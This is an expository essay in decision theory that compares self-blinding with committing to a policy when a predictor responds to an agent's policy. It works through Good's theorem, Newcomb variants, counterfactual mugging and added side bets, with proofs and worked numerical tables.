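# What an agent loses by blinding itself instead of committing to a policy

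## Why an agent would refuse free information

An agent can protect itself from its own response to a piece of information in two ways. It can blind itself, which means arranging in advance never to receive the information, or it can commit to a policy, which means binding itself to a particular response before the information arrives. On the standard theory of rational choice, neither should be necessary, because under certain assumptions free information never makes a rational agent worse off in expectation. One of those assumptions can fail when somebody else predicts how the agent will respond and acts on the prediction.

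A commuter can cycle to work or take the bus, and she may read a weather forecast before she leaves. The forecast is the *observation*, which is what the agent may learn before it acts. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, such as "cycle if the forecast is dry, take the bus if it is wet". "Take the bus whatever the forecast" is also a policy, called a *fixed action* because it ignores the observation. A commuter who never reads the forecast can choose only among fixed actions. Suppose that the forecast is always right, that half of all mornings are dry, that cycling is worth 10 on a dry morning and 0 on a wet one, and that the bus is worth 6 either way. Always cycling then averages 5, always taking the bus averages 6, and following the forecast averages 8. Each average is the policy's *ex ante value*, meaning its expected utility judged before the agent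 observes anything. The *value of information* is the change in ex ante value from being able to observe before acting, which here is 8 minus 6, or 2. A *predictor* is a party that predicts the agent's policy and acts on that prediction. The commuter's flatmate is a predictor if he has learnt her habits and plans to borrow the bicycle on wet mornings.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that the value of free information is never negative. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should make new observations. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners of Good's work in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 article by Hosiasson.

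In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow count information as "free" only if the agent spends no money or time and loses no opportunities in getting it, and the act of observing does not itself affect any event on which the success of an action depends.

The proof is short. Write $P(z)$ for the probability of observation $z$, and $u(a,z)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ given that $z$ is true. An agent that chooses without looking must pick one action for all cases, so the best it can get is

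$$V_{\text{blind}} = \max_a \sum_z P(z)\,u(a,z).$$

An agent that looks first can pick a separate action for each observation:

$$V_{\text{informed}} = \sum_z P(z)\,\max_a u(a,z).$$

Let $a^*$ be the action that the blind agent would choose. The informed agent can still choose $a^*$ whatever it observes, so $\max_a u(a,z) \ge u(a^*,z)$ for every observation $z$. Averaging both sides over $z$ with weights $P(z)$ gives $V_{\text{informed}} \ge V_{\text{blind}}$. The commuter who reads the forecast can always take the bus, as the commuter who ignores it does every day. She does so on wet mornings, but on dry mornings she chooses differently and gets 10 instead of 6.

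Ahmed and Salow compare the informed agent to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state of a federation. If it picks the best regime for each state, total income cannot be lower than under the best uniform regime, because no state does worse.

The theorem holds even if the information is unreliable. In another of their examples, a bettor can stake a dollar on a horse at even odds, and can first listen to a tipster whom she may not trust. She bets only if, after hearing the tip, she thinks the horse is more likely than not to win. If the tipster is worthless, the tip doesn't change her estimate, and if he is informative, it helps her avoid some bad bets or make some good ones. The tip may still mislead her on the day, but before she hears it, the option to listen can't lower her expected winnings.

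Some failures of the theorem don't involve prediction. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* discusses a reader who declines to find out who the villain of a crime novel is, because knowing would spoil the book. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions, where a glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand points at an odd number, two of the three candidates are even, and vice versa. An agent that looks and then buys a bet on "odd" or "even" for 60 cents, to win a dollar, will therefore always buy the losing one. Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will revise its probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalisation. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent without that certainty can be rationally required to turn down free information. These exceptions are real, but each depends on how the agent enjoys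 or processes what it learns. The failure that matters for blinding and commitment arises even for an agent that sees clearly and reasons without error.

### When the response changes the odds

Both formulas above use the same weights, $P(z)$. The proof assumes, in other words, that the chance of each observation does not depend on what the agent will do about it. For weather forecasts this is safe. With a predictor in the picture it may not be, and the value of a policy $\pi$ has to carry its own set of weights:

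$$V(\pi) = \sum_z P_\pi(z)\,u(\pi(z),z).$$

Choosing the best action after each observation still maximizes every $u(\pi(z),z)$, but it may also raise the probability of the observations the agent least wants to make.

The Parfit's hitchhiker problem has this structure. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a driver offers an agent dying in the desert a ride to the city for 1,000 dollars, which the agent would have to withdraw after arriving. The driver cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy and takes only those she judges will pay. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing a million dollars. The observation is whether the agent is in the city.

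| Policy once in the city | Value in the city | Value in the desert | Chance of reaching the city | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | 0.99 | −10,990 |
| Keep the money | 0 | −1,000,000 | 0.01 | −990,000 |

In the city, keeping the money leaves the agent 1,000 dollars better off than paying. In the desert, it has no choice to make. So after every observation, an agent that keeps the money does at least as well as one that pays, as we would expect from Good's argument. But its expected payoff, calculated before the driver decides, is 979,010 dollars lower.

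Transparent Newcomb has the same structure. Box A contains 1,000 dollars. Box B contains a million dollars if a predictor, right 99 per cent of the time, forecast that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing box B full; otherwise box B is empty. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether box B is full before it chooses. Whatever it sees, it gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes. But an agent that always takes both will usually find box B empty, and can expect only 11,000 dollars before it sees the boxes. An agent that leaves box A when box B is full, and takes it when box B is empty, can expect 990,010 dollars. The gap is again 979,010 dollars, as expected, since Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two problems as equivalent.

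The weights $P_\pi$ need a careful definition because the observation and the action depend on each other. One way to define them is to posit a function $f$ that turns the probabilities of the agent's future actions into probabilities of its observations. The policy turns probabilities of observations into probabilities of actions, so applying the policy and then $f$ maps each distribution over observations to a distribution over observations. If $f$ is continuous and there are finitely many possible observations, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this combined map leaves at least one distribution unchanged, so every policy has at least one set of observation probabilities consistent with it.

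A predictor's question can have no correct answer, or more than one. The Arbital entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* mentions an agent that takes both boxes if it sees that box B is full and only box B if it sees that it is empty. A predictor that fills box B exactly when it expects the agent to take one box cannot forecast this agent correctly, and the only consistent odds of the box being full are one half. In the desert problem, a driver who asks only whether a willing payer will end up paying can be right either way, because she will pay if rescued and won't if left behind. The usual statements of both problems avoid this trouble by having the predictor ask what the agent would do *if* it saw the full box, or the city. The agent's policy specifies what it would do, and that determines the weights.

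### Who would decline to look

Whether an agent refuses free information depends on how it evaluates its acts. Decision theorists distinguish two main types of agent. A *causal agent* considers only what its act brings about. An *evidential agent* also considers what its act indicates, including about a prediction already made. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) has both agents evaluate an act by summing utilities weighted by probabilities. The evidential agent uses the probability of an outcome conditional on the act, while the causal agent uses a probability that an act can alter only through its effects.

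Causal and evidential agents choose differently in the original Newcomb's problem, in which box B is opaque and its contents depend on a forecast of whether the agent will take one box or two. The causal agent takes both boxes because the money is either in box B or not, and box A adds 1,000 dollars in either case. The evidential agent takes only box B because it should expect 990,000 dollars on learning that it takes one box, but 11,000 on learning that it takes two.

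If box B is transparent, however, the evidential agent also takes both boxes. Once it can see whether the million is there, leaving box A behind gives it no further evidence about box B and only loses it 1,000 dollars. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor forecasts the blindfolded choice, the blindfold is worth 979,000 dollars to the agent, because it turns the transparent problem back into the opaque one. The blindfold doesn't help a causal agent, which takes both boxes whether or not it can see inside box B.

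Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case, Newcomb Revelation, in which the agent explicitly chooses whether to stay ignorant. The agent faces the ordinary Newcomb problem but may look inside the opaque box for free before deciding, and the predictor has taken its response to this offer into account. An evidential agent should decline, because if it looks it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so looking is strong evidence that the box is empty.

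Good's formula greatly overvalues looking here. Suppose an agent is nearly certain that it will refuse to look and then take one box, and so is nearly certain that box B is full. The formula then puts almost all its weight on "full", adds the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes, and values looking at close to $1,001,000. But the agent's confidence that the box is full depended on its not looking. Schwarz identifies the condition that fails. For an evidential agent, the proof requires each observation to be equally probable given that the agent looks and given that it takes any particular action without looking. Here "empty" is improbable given that the agent takes one box without looking, but very probable given that it looks.

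A causal agent can also have reason to refuse free information, though the evidential cases are starker. Schwarz imagines a predictor who has put 1 dollar in a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window at the rain, and 2 dollars in a white box if she did not. The agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely. Without looking, it takes the white box, worth 1 dollar in expectation. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this and will switch to the black box, which from its present standpoint is worth only 50 cents. The agent therefore avoids looking, even though the weather has no bearing on which box is better.

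### Two remedies

An agent that foresees such a loss can remove the observation or fix its response. *Self-blinding* means arranging in advance not to receive the observation. The agent must then choose an action that doesn't depend on the observation, and it avoids the loss if the predictor rewards the action it would pick. *Policy commitment* means binding oneself, before observing, to a policy that may depend on the observation. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the sailors blind themselves to the Sirens' song by stopping their ears with wax, while Ulysses commits to a policy by listening while tied to the mast.

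Ulysses needs to commit because he expects the song to change what he wants. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) show that an agent whose values never change can need commitment, which they call "binding", just as much. In their puzzle, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another, and she loses her place in Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so if her choices do not influence one another, she takes them all. If she can bind herself at the start to taking only the first million pieces, she gets to eat those and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his coauthors hold that an Eve who cannot bind herself suffers because she lacks an ability, not because she has reasoned badly.

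Meacham distinguishes two readings of the ability to bind oneself. On the first, the agent has an extra option at the outset that leads straight to the result the plan would have produced. On the second, it has the willpower to carry out the plan when the time comes. Meacham argues that Arntzenius and colleagues need the first reading, because an agent that still follows standard decision theory at every step cannot carry out a plan that the theory rejects. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, concludes that an agent that has bound itself to take one box executes the plan like an automaton, without deciding to take one box when the moment arrives.

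An agent can commit to a policy without seeing anything. Ahmed and Salow point out that a bettor can program a computer to place her bet according to a fact she never learns, and they argue that a rational agent should want to make its act depend on how things are. Looking first is only one way to do this. Timing also matters when a predictor is involved. A causal agent gladly binds itself to taking one box before the forecast, when doing so can still cause the predictor to fill the box, but sees no point in it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares think a better theory would need neither blinding nor commitment. Under their functional decision theory, an agent acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it never has a reason to avoid information.

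Transparent Newcomb lets us compare the two remedies for an agent that needs either to blind itself or to commit to a policy. The blindfolded evidential agent takes only box B and can expect 990,000 dollars. An agent committed to leaving box A if box B is full, and to taking it if box B is empty, can expect 990,010. The committed agent gains the extra ten dollars because, in the one case in a hundred in which the predictor errs, it sees the empty box and collects 1,000 dollars, while the blindfolded agent gets nothing. This difference, the ex ante value of the best policy minus that of the best fixed action, is the *collateral loss* of blinding. Here the loss is trivial compared with the 979,000 dollars gained. Whether blinding is a sensible remedy in general depends on how large the loss can become, and on whether blinding can ever do better than commitment.

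## Proof that blinding cannot beat a free and reliable commitment

An agent that might misuse an observation can look and then decide, blind itself, or commit to a policy before looking. A free and reliable commitment is never worse than either alternative, and the proof is short.

### Three values

Let $Z$ be the set of possible observations and $A$ the set of actions, both finite. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies, and $F$ the set of fixed ones, which take the same action whatever the observation. With two actions and three possible observations, there are eight policies, two of them fixed. $V(\pi)$ is the ex ante value of policy $\pi$, including the effects of what a predictor does after forecasting $\pi$.

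An agent that looks without committing itself still follows a policy, even if it has never thought of one, because there is something it will in fact do after each observation. Call that policy $\pi_{\text{look}}$. The three courses are then worth

$$V_{\text{look}} = V(\pi_{\text{look}}), \qquad V_{\text{fixed}} = \max_{\pi \in F} V(\pi), \qquad V_{\text{policy}} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi).$$

Every fixed action is a policy, so $F$ is a subset of $\Pi$. The maximum over a set can't be smaller than the maximum over one of its subsets, so $V_{\text{policy}} \ge V_{\text{fixed}}$. The policy $\pi_{\text{look}}$ also belongs to $\Pi$, so $V_{\text{policy}} \ge V_{\text{look}}$. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make the comparison with looking in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where they point out that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations,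 but the reverse isn't always possible.

The proof assumes nothing about $V$ except that it gives each policy one definite value. It therefore still holds if the policy changes the odds of the observations, as in the desert, or if what the agent would do after one observation changes its payoff after another. A best policy exists because there are finitely many policies. Eve, in the apple puzzle of Arntzenius and his coauthors, has no best policy, because whatever number of pieces she binds herself to taking, one more would be better.

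The policies the agent can commit to must include the fixed actions, which ignore the signal. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that has a set of probability distributions and judges a policy by its worst expected value across the set. Free information can't lower the value this agent can guarantee itself if the agent may ignore the signal, but it can do harm if the agent has to act on the signal.

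The agent must also compare policies using the probabilities it had before observing anything. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection" for this reason. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that ranks the policies only after seeing that the box is full assigns probability 1 to the box being full, so it picks a policy of taking both boxes.

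### Collateral loss

In this notation, the collateral loss of blinding is

$$L = V_{\text{policy}} - V_{\text{fixed}}.$$

The difference $V_{\text{policy}} - V_{\text{fixed}}$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when some fixed action is among the best policies. It is also the value of information to an agent that can commit, since such an agent gets $V_{\text{policy}}$ with the observation and $V_{\text{fixed}}$ without it. So commitment restores Good's conclusion that free information never hurts, even when a predictor is present. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves a similar result for games in which a receiver acts on what a sender conveys. Learning something beforehand can hurt the receiver by leading to a worse equilibrium, but not if the receiver can commit to a strategy.

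For an agent that can't commit, the value of information is $V_{\text{look}} - V_{\text{fixed}}$, and nothing in the proof settles its sign. Rearranging the definitions gives the gain from blinding:

$$V_{\text{fixed}} - V_{\text{look}} = (V_{\text{policy}} - V_{\text{look}}) - L.$$

The bracket is what the agent loses by deciding on the spot. Blinding avoids that loss but brings a loss of $L$. The commuter with the weather forecast loses nothing by deciding on the spot and would lose 2 by blinding herself, so she should look at the forecast. The evidential agent in transparent Newcomb loses 979,010 dollars by deciding on the spot and only 10 by blinding itself, so it should blind itself.

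Blinding sometimes does as well as commitment. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, a trading agent sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is coming, and who predicts the agent perfectly, writes to demand 100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher explains this in the letter. An evidential agent that reads it pays, because paying indicates that there is no scandal. An agent disposed to pay loses 100.2 million dollars on average, while an agent committed to refusing loses only 0.6 million, all of it from the scandal. An evidential agent that never opens its post does equally well, because paying without having read the letter would tell it nothing about the scandal. The best policy is a fixed action,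 keeping the money, so $L$ is zero.

### The coin case

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov describes a predictor that has tossed a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. In Nesov's version, the request reveals that the coin fell tails. We can let the agent act blind by replacing the request with a form that the agent receives whichever way the coin falls. On tails, signing the form costs the agent 100 dollars. On heads, the form has no effect, and the predictor pays 10,000 dollars if the agent would have signed on tails.

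An uncommitted agent that sees tails has no reason to sign. The coin has landed, and signing costs 100 dollars and brings nothing in return. Causal and evidential agents agree on this, since once the agent knows that the coin fell tails, signing is not even a sign of good news. The predictor foresees the refusal and pays nothing on heads, so looking is worth 0. An agent that always signs gets

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950.$$

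The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that if the stakes are high enough, a predictor barely better than chance creates a problem of this kind. If the predictor forecasts either kind of agent correctly with probability $r$, signing is worth $5{,}000r - 50$ and refusing is worth $5{,}000(1-r)$, so signing is better when $r$ exceeds 0.505.

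No policy improves on 4,950 dollars, because what the agent does on heads makes no difference. The collateral loss is therefore zero, and an agent that signs without looking does as well as one that commits. The value of information to an uncommitted agent is minus 4,950 dollars.

### An impostor

A small change to the coin case makes blinding costly within a single decision. The numbers are made up for illustration and don't come from published results. The form is genuine with probability 0.8. Otherwise it comes from an impostor, who takes 5,000 dollars if the agent signs, however the coin fell. One message reveals both who sent the form and how the coin fell, so the agent can't learn one without the other.

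| Course | Genuine, heads (0.4) | Genuine, tails (0.4) | Impostor (0.2) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then decide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign without looking | 10,000 | −100 | −5,000 | 2,960 |
| Commit to signing only genuine forms | 10,000 | −100 | 0 | 3,960 |

The agent that looks without committing turns the impostor away, but it also refuses to sign on tails, so it earns nothing from the predictor. The blinded agent gets the predictor's money but pays the impostor. Only the committed agent gets the money and keeps the impostor out. The collateral loss from blinding is 1,000 dollars, the 5,000-dollar theft times its probability of 0.2. Knowing how the coin fell tempts the agent to refuse, while knowing who sent the form only helps it. Both facts come in one message, so an agent that blinds itself to one also misses the other.

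The loss from blinding first rises with the risk of fraud, then falls. Let $q$ be the probability of an impostor. When $q$ is below about 0.497, the blinded agent does best to sign, and it loses $5{,}000q$ dollars compared with the committed agent. When $q$ is higher, it does best to refuse every form, which protects it from the impostor but gives up the predictor's offer, so it loses $4{,}950(1-q)$ dollars. The loss is greatest, about 2,487 dollars, at the threshold where signing and refusing are equally good.

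### When others respond to the looking

The proof assumes that value depends only on the policy. That fails if somebody rewards or punishes the agent for having looked, whatever it then does, as in Schwarz's Rain case in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The predictor fills the white box only if she expects the agent not to look out of the window. If she is always right, the white box is empty whenever the agent looks. The policy "take the white box, rain or shine" is therefore worth 2 dollars to an agent that doesn't look and nothing to one that does. An agent that looks can get at most the 1 dollar in the black box, whatever policy it has committed to, so blinding beats any commitment that involves looking.

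Blinding does not beat a commitment that involves no looking. Suppose the agent leaves its choice to a machine with a rain sensor and never learns about the weather. If the predictor cares only about whether the agent looks, she fills the white box, and the machine can be set to take it in any weather. The comparison of policies with fixed actions holds again, because the predictor treats the agent the same way whether it blinds itself or uses the machine.

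The inequality holds in Schwarz's Middle Knowledge case, although the case looks similar. A psychologist works out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone who has seen where the dollar went then offers the agent a note naming the box, and the agent is 90 per cent confident that the note is true. A causal agent that declines the note is sure to get the dollar. If it reads the note, it will take the box the note names, and it can expect only 90 cents. The expected loss of 10 cents comes from following the note. Reading the note does not move the dollar, so an agent that could commit to ignoring the note would lose nothing by reading it.

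Game theorists have long known that a player can do worse with more information even when nobody else learns anything new. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that this finding compares equilibria of two different games. He shows that if both situations are embedded in one larger game with incomplete information, a player whose information alone becomes finer can't be worse off at equilibrium. His result doesn't cover the Rain case, because the predictor knows whether the agent will look and fills the boxes accordingly.

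### What the commitment costs

An agent that must pay to commit should do so, rather than blind itself, only when the price is below the collateral loss. In the impostor case, it should pay up to 1,000 dollars. In the plain coin case, an evidential agent that can blind itself for free should pay nothing.

Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits 1,000 dollars if it refuses the predictor's request. On tails the agent then prefers losing 100 dollars to losing 1,000, so it pays and never forfeits anything. The wording of the contract matters when there is also an impostor. Suppose the contract penalizes every refusal because the third party can't tell a genuine form from a false one. The agent still refuses the impostor, since losing 1,000 dollars is better than having 5,000 stolen, but it forfeits 1,000 dollars in one case out of five and its ex ante value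 falls to 3,760. If the penalty were above 5,000 dollars, the agent would sign everything and get 2,960, the same as when it is blind. A commitment that can't distinguish between the senders may only commit the agent to a fixed action.

More power to commit can't hurt an agent that is free not to use it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) makes this point about a player who can commit to some features of a strategy but not others. Extra commitment power only removes constraints from the player's optimization, so it never lowers the utility she can obtain, although the gains may come in sudden jumps. The inequality also assumes that the agent will carry out the policy, which an unreliable commitment cannot guarantee.

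### What the blinded agent chooses

$V_{\text{fixed}}$ is the value of the best fixed action, but a blinded agent may choose a different action. A blindfolded causal agent in transparent Newcomb still takes both boxes, so its ex ante value is 11,000 dollars, while the best fixed action is worth 990,000 dollars.

The coin case has the same result if the predictor makes its forecast before the agent acts. A blinded causal agent reasons that signing has a 50% chance of costing it 100 dollars and can't change the forecast, so it refuses. The predictor has foreseen this, so the agent gets 0, as it would have by looking at the coin. If the predictor instead waited to read the form, the agent would sign, because its signature would then cause the payment. The predictor could learn what it needs from the form because an agent that can't see the coin does the same thing on heads as on tails.

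None of this affects the inequality. If the blinded agent picks a worse fixed action than it could have, commitment to the best policy beats blinding by more than $L$. But a causal agent may also fail to choose the best commitment, since it sees no point in binding itself once the predictor has the information she needs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a forecast based on the agent's DNA at birth, where a causal agent choosing at any later time still favours taking both boxes.

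Cooper and colleagues also study a line of argument on which a causal agent takes one box after all. If the predictor forecasts by running a simulation, the agent should perhaps consider that it may itself be the simulation, in which case taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box B. At even odds, taking one box comes out ahead by

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

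dollars. For an agent that reasons like this, the blindfold does work in transparent Newcomb, provided that the predictor simulates it with the blindfold on.

### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow reach the same inequality while examining how much of Good's theorem holds without its debatable premises. They defend a principle they call Conditionality: a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so, where a question is a list of possible answers exactly one of which is true. Suppose an agent must bet on heads or tails and may let its bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. It has four options: heads in either case, tails in either case, heads only if it rains, and tails only if it rains. The first two depend on the rain only "vacuously", but including them makes the principle so secure because the agent keeps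 everything it could have chosen before, so its best option can't be worse. The argument assumes only that a numerical scale can represent the agent's preferences, which is much less than Good assumed.

Ahmed and Salow need two more premises to get from Conditionality to Good's theorem, and they have a counterexample to each. The first, "Questions", is that any observation gives the complete answer to some question that one could have specified in advance. The second, "Equivalence", is that, for a rational agent, learning the answer and then choosing leads to the same outcome as choosing in advance how the act will depend on the answer.

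The unmarked clock is the counterexample to "Questions". A glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open if the hand points to 53, and 51, 52 and 53 open if it points to 52. These two findings are compatible, so they can't be rival answers to one question. An agent that looks always buys the losing bet, whereas a machine that read the exact position could buy the winning one for 60 cents and collect a dollar. Ahmed and Salow reply that the problem remains, at a suitably adjusted price, even if a real glance would leave the agent surest of the middle position, as long as each neighbouring position keeps more than a quarter of the probability.

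Against "Equivalence" they use the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about risk. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and four gambles pay out in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| $a_4$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ but $a_4$ to $a_3$. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, because $a_1$ differs from $a_2$ exactly as $a_3$ differs from $a_4$. Some decision theorists nonetheless regard the combination as rational. Suppose an agent with these preferences learns, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, $a_1$ pays the same as $a_2$, and $a_3$ the same as $a_4$. If it isn't, choosing between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is the same problem as choosing between $a_3$ and $a_4$, so the agent can't keep both of its original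 preferences. In at least one of the two choices, the information can only make the agent willing to take a gamble that it now rejects, so it would rather not know. It has no objection to choosing a policy in advance, because one available policy is "take $a_4$ whatever the answer".

The coin case is a harder test for Conditionality, because Ahmed and Salow's formal statement treats an act as a list of payoffs, one for each way the world might be. A dependent act gets its payoff in each case from the act it prescribes in that case. Signing pays 10,000 on heads and −100 on tails, and refusing pays 0 on both. Combining these payoffs case by case gives the wrong value for two of the four policies:

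| On heads | On tails | Value from combined payoffs | Actual ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Sign | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Sign | Refuse | 5,000 | 0 |
| Refuse | Sign | −50 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

An agent that relied on the combined payoffs would sign on heads, refuse on tails and expect 5,000 dollars. It would get nothing, 4,950 dollars less than an agent that signs blind. The construction attaches the predictor's 10,000 dollars to signing on heads, but the predictor pays for a disposition to sign on tails.

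Including the forecast in the description of the world fixes this. The cases are then tails, heads with a forecast that the agent would sign, and heads with a forecast that it would refuse. Each policy has a definite payoff in each case, and Ahmed and Salow's formal result holds for any numerical ranking of acts, including one that gives 4,950 to signing on tails and 0 to refusing. Conditionality therefore covers the coin case. But it guarantees only that the agent does at least as well by its own ranking, and a causal agent that chooses after the forecast will rank refusing on tails above signing, because refusing pays more on tails and the same on heads.

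"Equivalence" fails in the coin case too, for a reason that Ahmed and Salow don't discuss. They hold that the premise follows, given some mild assumptions, from the independence axiom, the part of expected utility theory that Allais preferences violate. The agent in the coin case doesn't violate this axiom. It maximizes expected utility at every step, yet it gets 0 if it learns how the coin fell before choosing and 4,950 if it chooses its policy in advance. Good could reply that looking isn't free for this agent, because the predictor won't pay an agent that will look and then refuse. That reply saves the theorem, but the theorem then no longer applies to any case with such a predictor. Conditionality still applies, and an agent that follows it in the impostor case, ranking policies by their ex ante value, signs the genuine form and refuses the false one.

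## How the loss grows when many decisions share one observation

In the plain coin case, the agent loses nothing by blinding itself, because the best policy is to sign the form whichever way the coin fell. But the agent may have other uses for knowing how the coin fell, such as winning a bet. If it covers its eyes so that it won't refuse the predictor, it gives up those uses too. The loss grows with the number of other decisions that depend on the same observation, and with how much the observation would improve each one.

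### The additive formula

A decision is *harmless* if responding to the observation brings no penalty, either from a predictor or from the agent's own later choices. For example, choosing between the bicycle and the bus after reading the forecast is harmless as long as no flatmate is waiting to borrow the bicycle.

Consider an agent with one protected decision, in which a predictor responds to its policy, and $n$ harmless ones. If it blinds itself, it does so for all of them. Assume that the payoffs add up, that the predictor ignores the harmless decisions, and that the agent's policy doesn't change the odds of the observation. Write $\pi_0$ for the agent's policy in the protected decision and $\pi_i$ for its policy in harmless decision $i$. Then

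$$V(\pi_0,\dots,\pi_n) = V_0(\pi_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(\pi_i).$$

No term depends on what the agent does in another decision, so the agent can maximize each term separately. A committed agent picks the best policy in each decision, and a blinded agent picks the best fixed action in each. Subtracting the second total from the first gives

$$L = L_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i,$$

where $L_0$ is the collateral loss within the protected decision and $v_i$ is the value of information in harmless decision $i$. Good's theorem applies to every harmless decision, so no $v_i$ is negative. Another harmless decision can increase the loss or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it.

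De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that values of information add up in this way for decisions without a predictor. He also proves a converse. Suppose one decision problem gives information at least as much value as a second does, whatever the information and the agent's prior beliefs. Then the first problem is equivalent to facing the second and a separate third problem in parallel, with their payoffs added.

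The proof uses a problem's *value function*, which gives the highest expected utility the agent can get at each set of probabilities it might hold. This function is always convex, and the value of information is the function's average value after the agent learns something minus its value before. If the first problem always gives information at least as much value as the second does, the difference between their value functions is convex too. De Lara shows that any such convex difference is the value function of some decision problem, and that problem is the one to add to the second. So adding parallel decisions is, in effect, the only change that never reduces the loss from blinding, whatever information the agent hides from itself.

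### Side bets on the coin

Suppose the agent in the coin case also has $n$ free side bets, each paying 100 dollars if it names the side the coin landed on. The agent learns the results only after it has signed or refused the form. These bets are invented for illustration, and the figures below are calculated from them, not taken from published results.

An agent that looks wins every side bet but refuses to sign on tails, so it gets nothing from the predictor and totals $100n$ dollars. A blinded agent that signs gets 4,950 dollars from the protected decision and wins each side bet half the time, so it totals $4{,}950 + 50n$ dollars. A committed agent signs on tails and still names the coin correctly in every side bet, so it totals $4{,}950 + 100n$ dollars.

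| Side bets | Look, then decide | Blind and sign | Commit to signing | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,450 | 5,950 | 500 |
| 99 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 14,850 | 4,950 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 14,950 | 24,950 | 10,000 |

Blinding is better than looking when there are fewer than 99 side bets, and the two are equal at 99. With 200 bets, the blinded agent is 5,050 dollars worse off than if it had looked and given up the predictor's money. The number of bets matters only because it increases the total stake, so one side bet of 9,900 dollars would have the same effect as 99 bets of 100 dollars.

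The blinded agent can reduce its risk but not its expected loss. If it names heads in every bet, it wins all of them or none. If it names heads in half the bets and tails in the rest, it is sure to win half. Both plans average 50 dollars a bet.

An agent without a commitment should pay no more for one than the difference between the last course and the better of the other two. That difference is 500 dollars with ten side bets and 4,950 with 99. The loss from blinding grows without limit as bets are added, but the loss from being unable to commit stays at 4,950 dollars beyond 99 bets, because the agent's best alternative is then to look, collect on every side bet and give up the predictor's money.

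When the protected decision has a loss of its own, fewer side bets are enough to make looking better than blinding. In the impostor case, $L_0$ is 1,000 dollars, and ten side bets on the coin raise the total loss to 1,500 dollars. With $n$ side bets, blinding earns $2{,}960 + 50n$ and looking earns $100n$, so blinding is better only up to 59 bets.

### What sets the loss per decision

The loss of 50 dollars per bet comes from the coin being fair. Take a bet that pays 100 dollars for correctly naming which of two events occurred, where one has probability $p$. An informed agent always wins. A blinded agent names the likelier event and wins with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. The loss from blinding is therefore

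$$100 \times \min(p, 1-p).$$

The loss per bet is 100 dollars times the probability that the most likely outcome doesn't happen. With two possible events, that is 50 dollars at even odds, 10 dollars if one event is 90 per cent likely, and 1 dollar if one is 99 per cent likely, so a blinded agent loses little when it could have guessed what was hidden. If the agent has to name the roll of a fair die, it loses about 83 dollars a bet.

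A small loss per side bet isn't enough to make blinding worthwhile, because the odds of the observation also affect the value of signing. If the coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time, signing is worth 9,899 dollars and each side bet made blind costs 1 dollar, so it takes 9,899 side bets to cancel the benefit of blinding. If the coin lands heads only 1 per cent of the time, each side bet made blind still costs 1 dollar, but signing is worth only 1 dollar, so a single side bet cancels the benefit.

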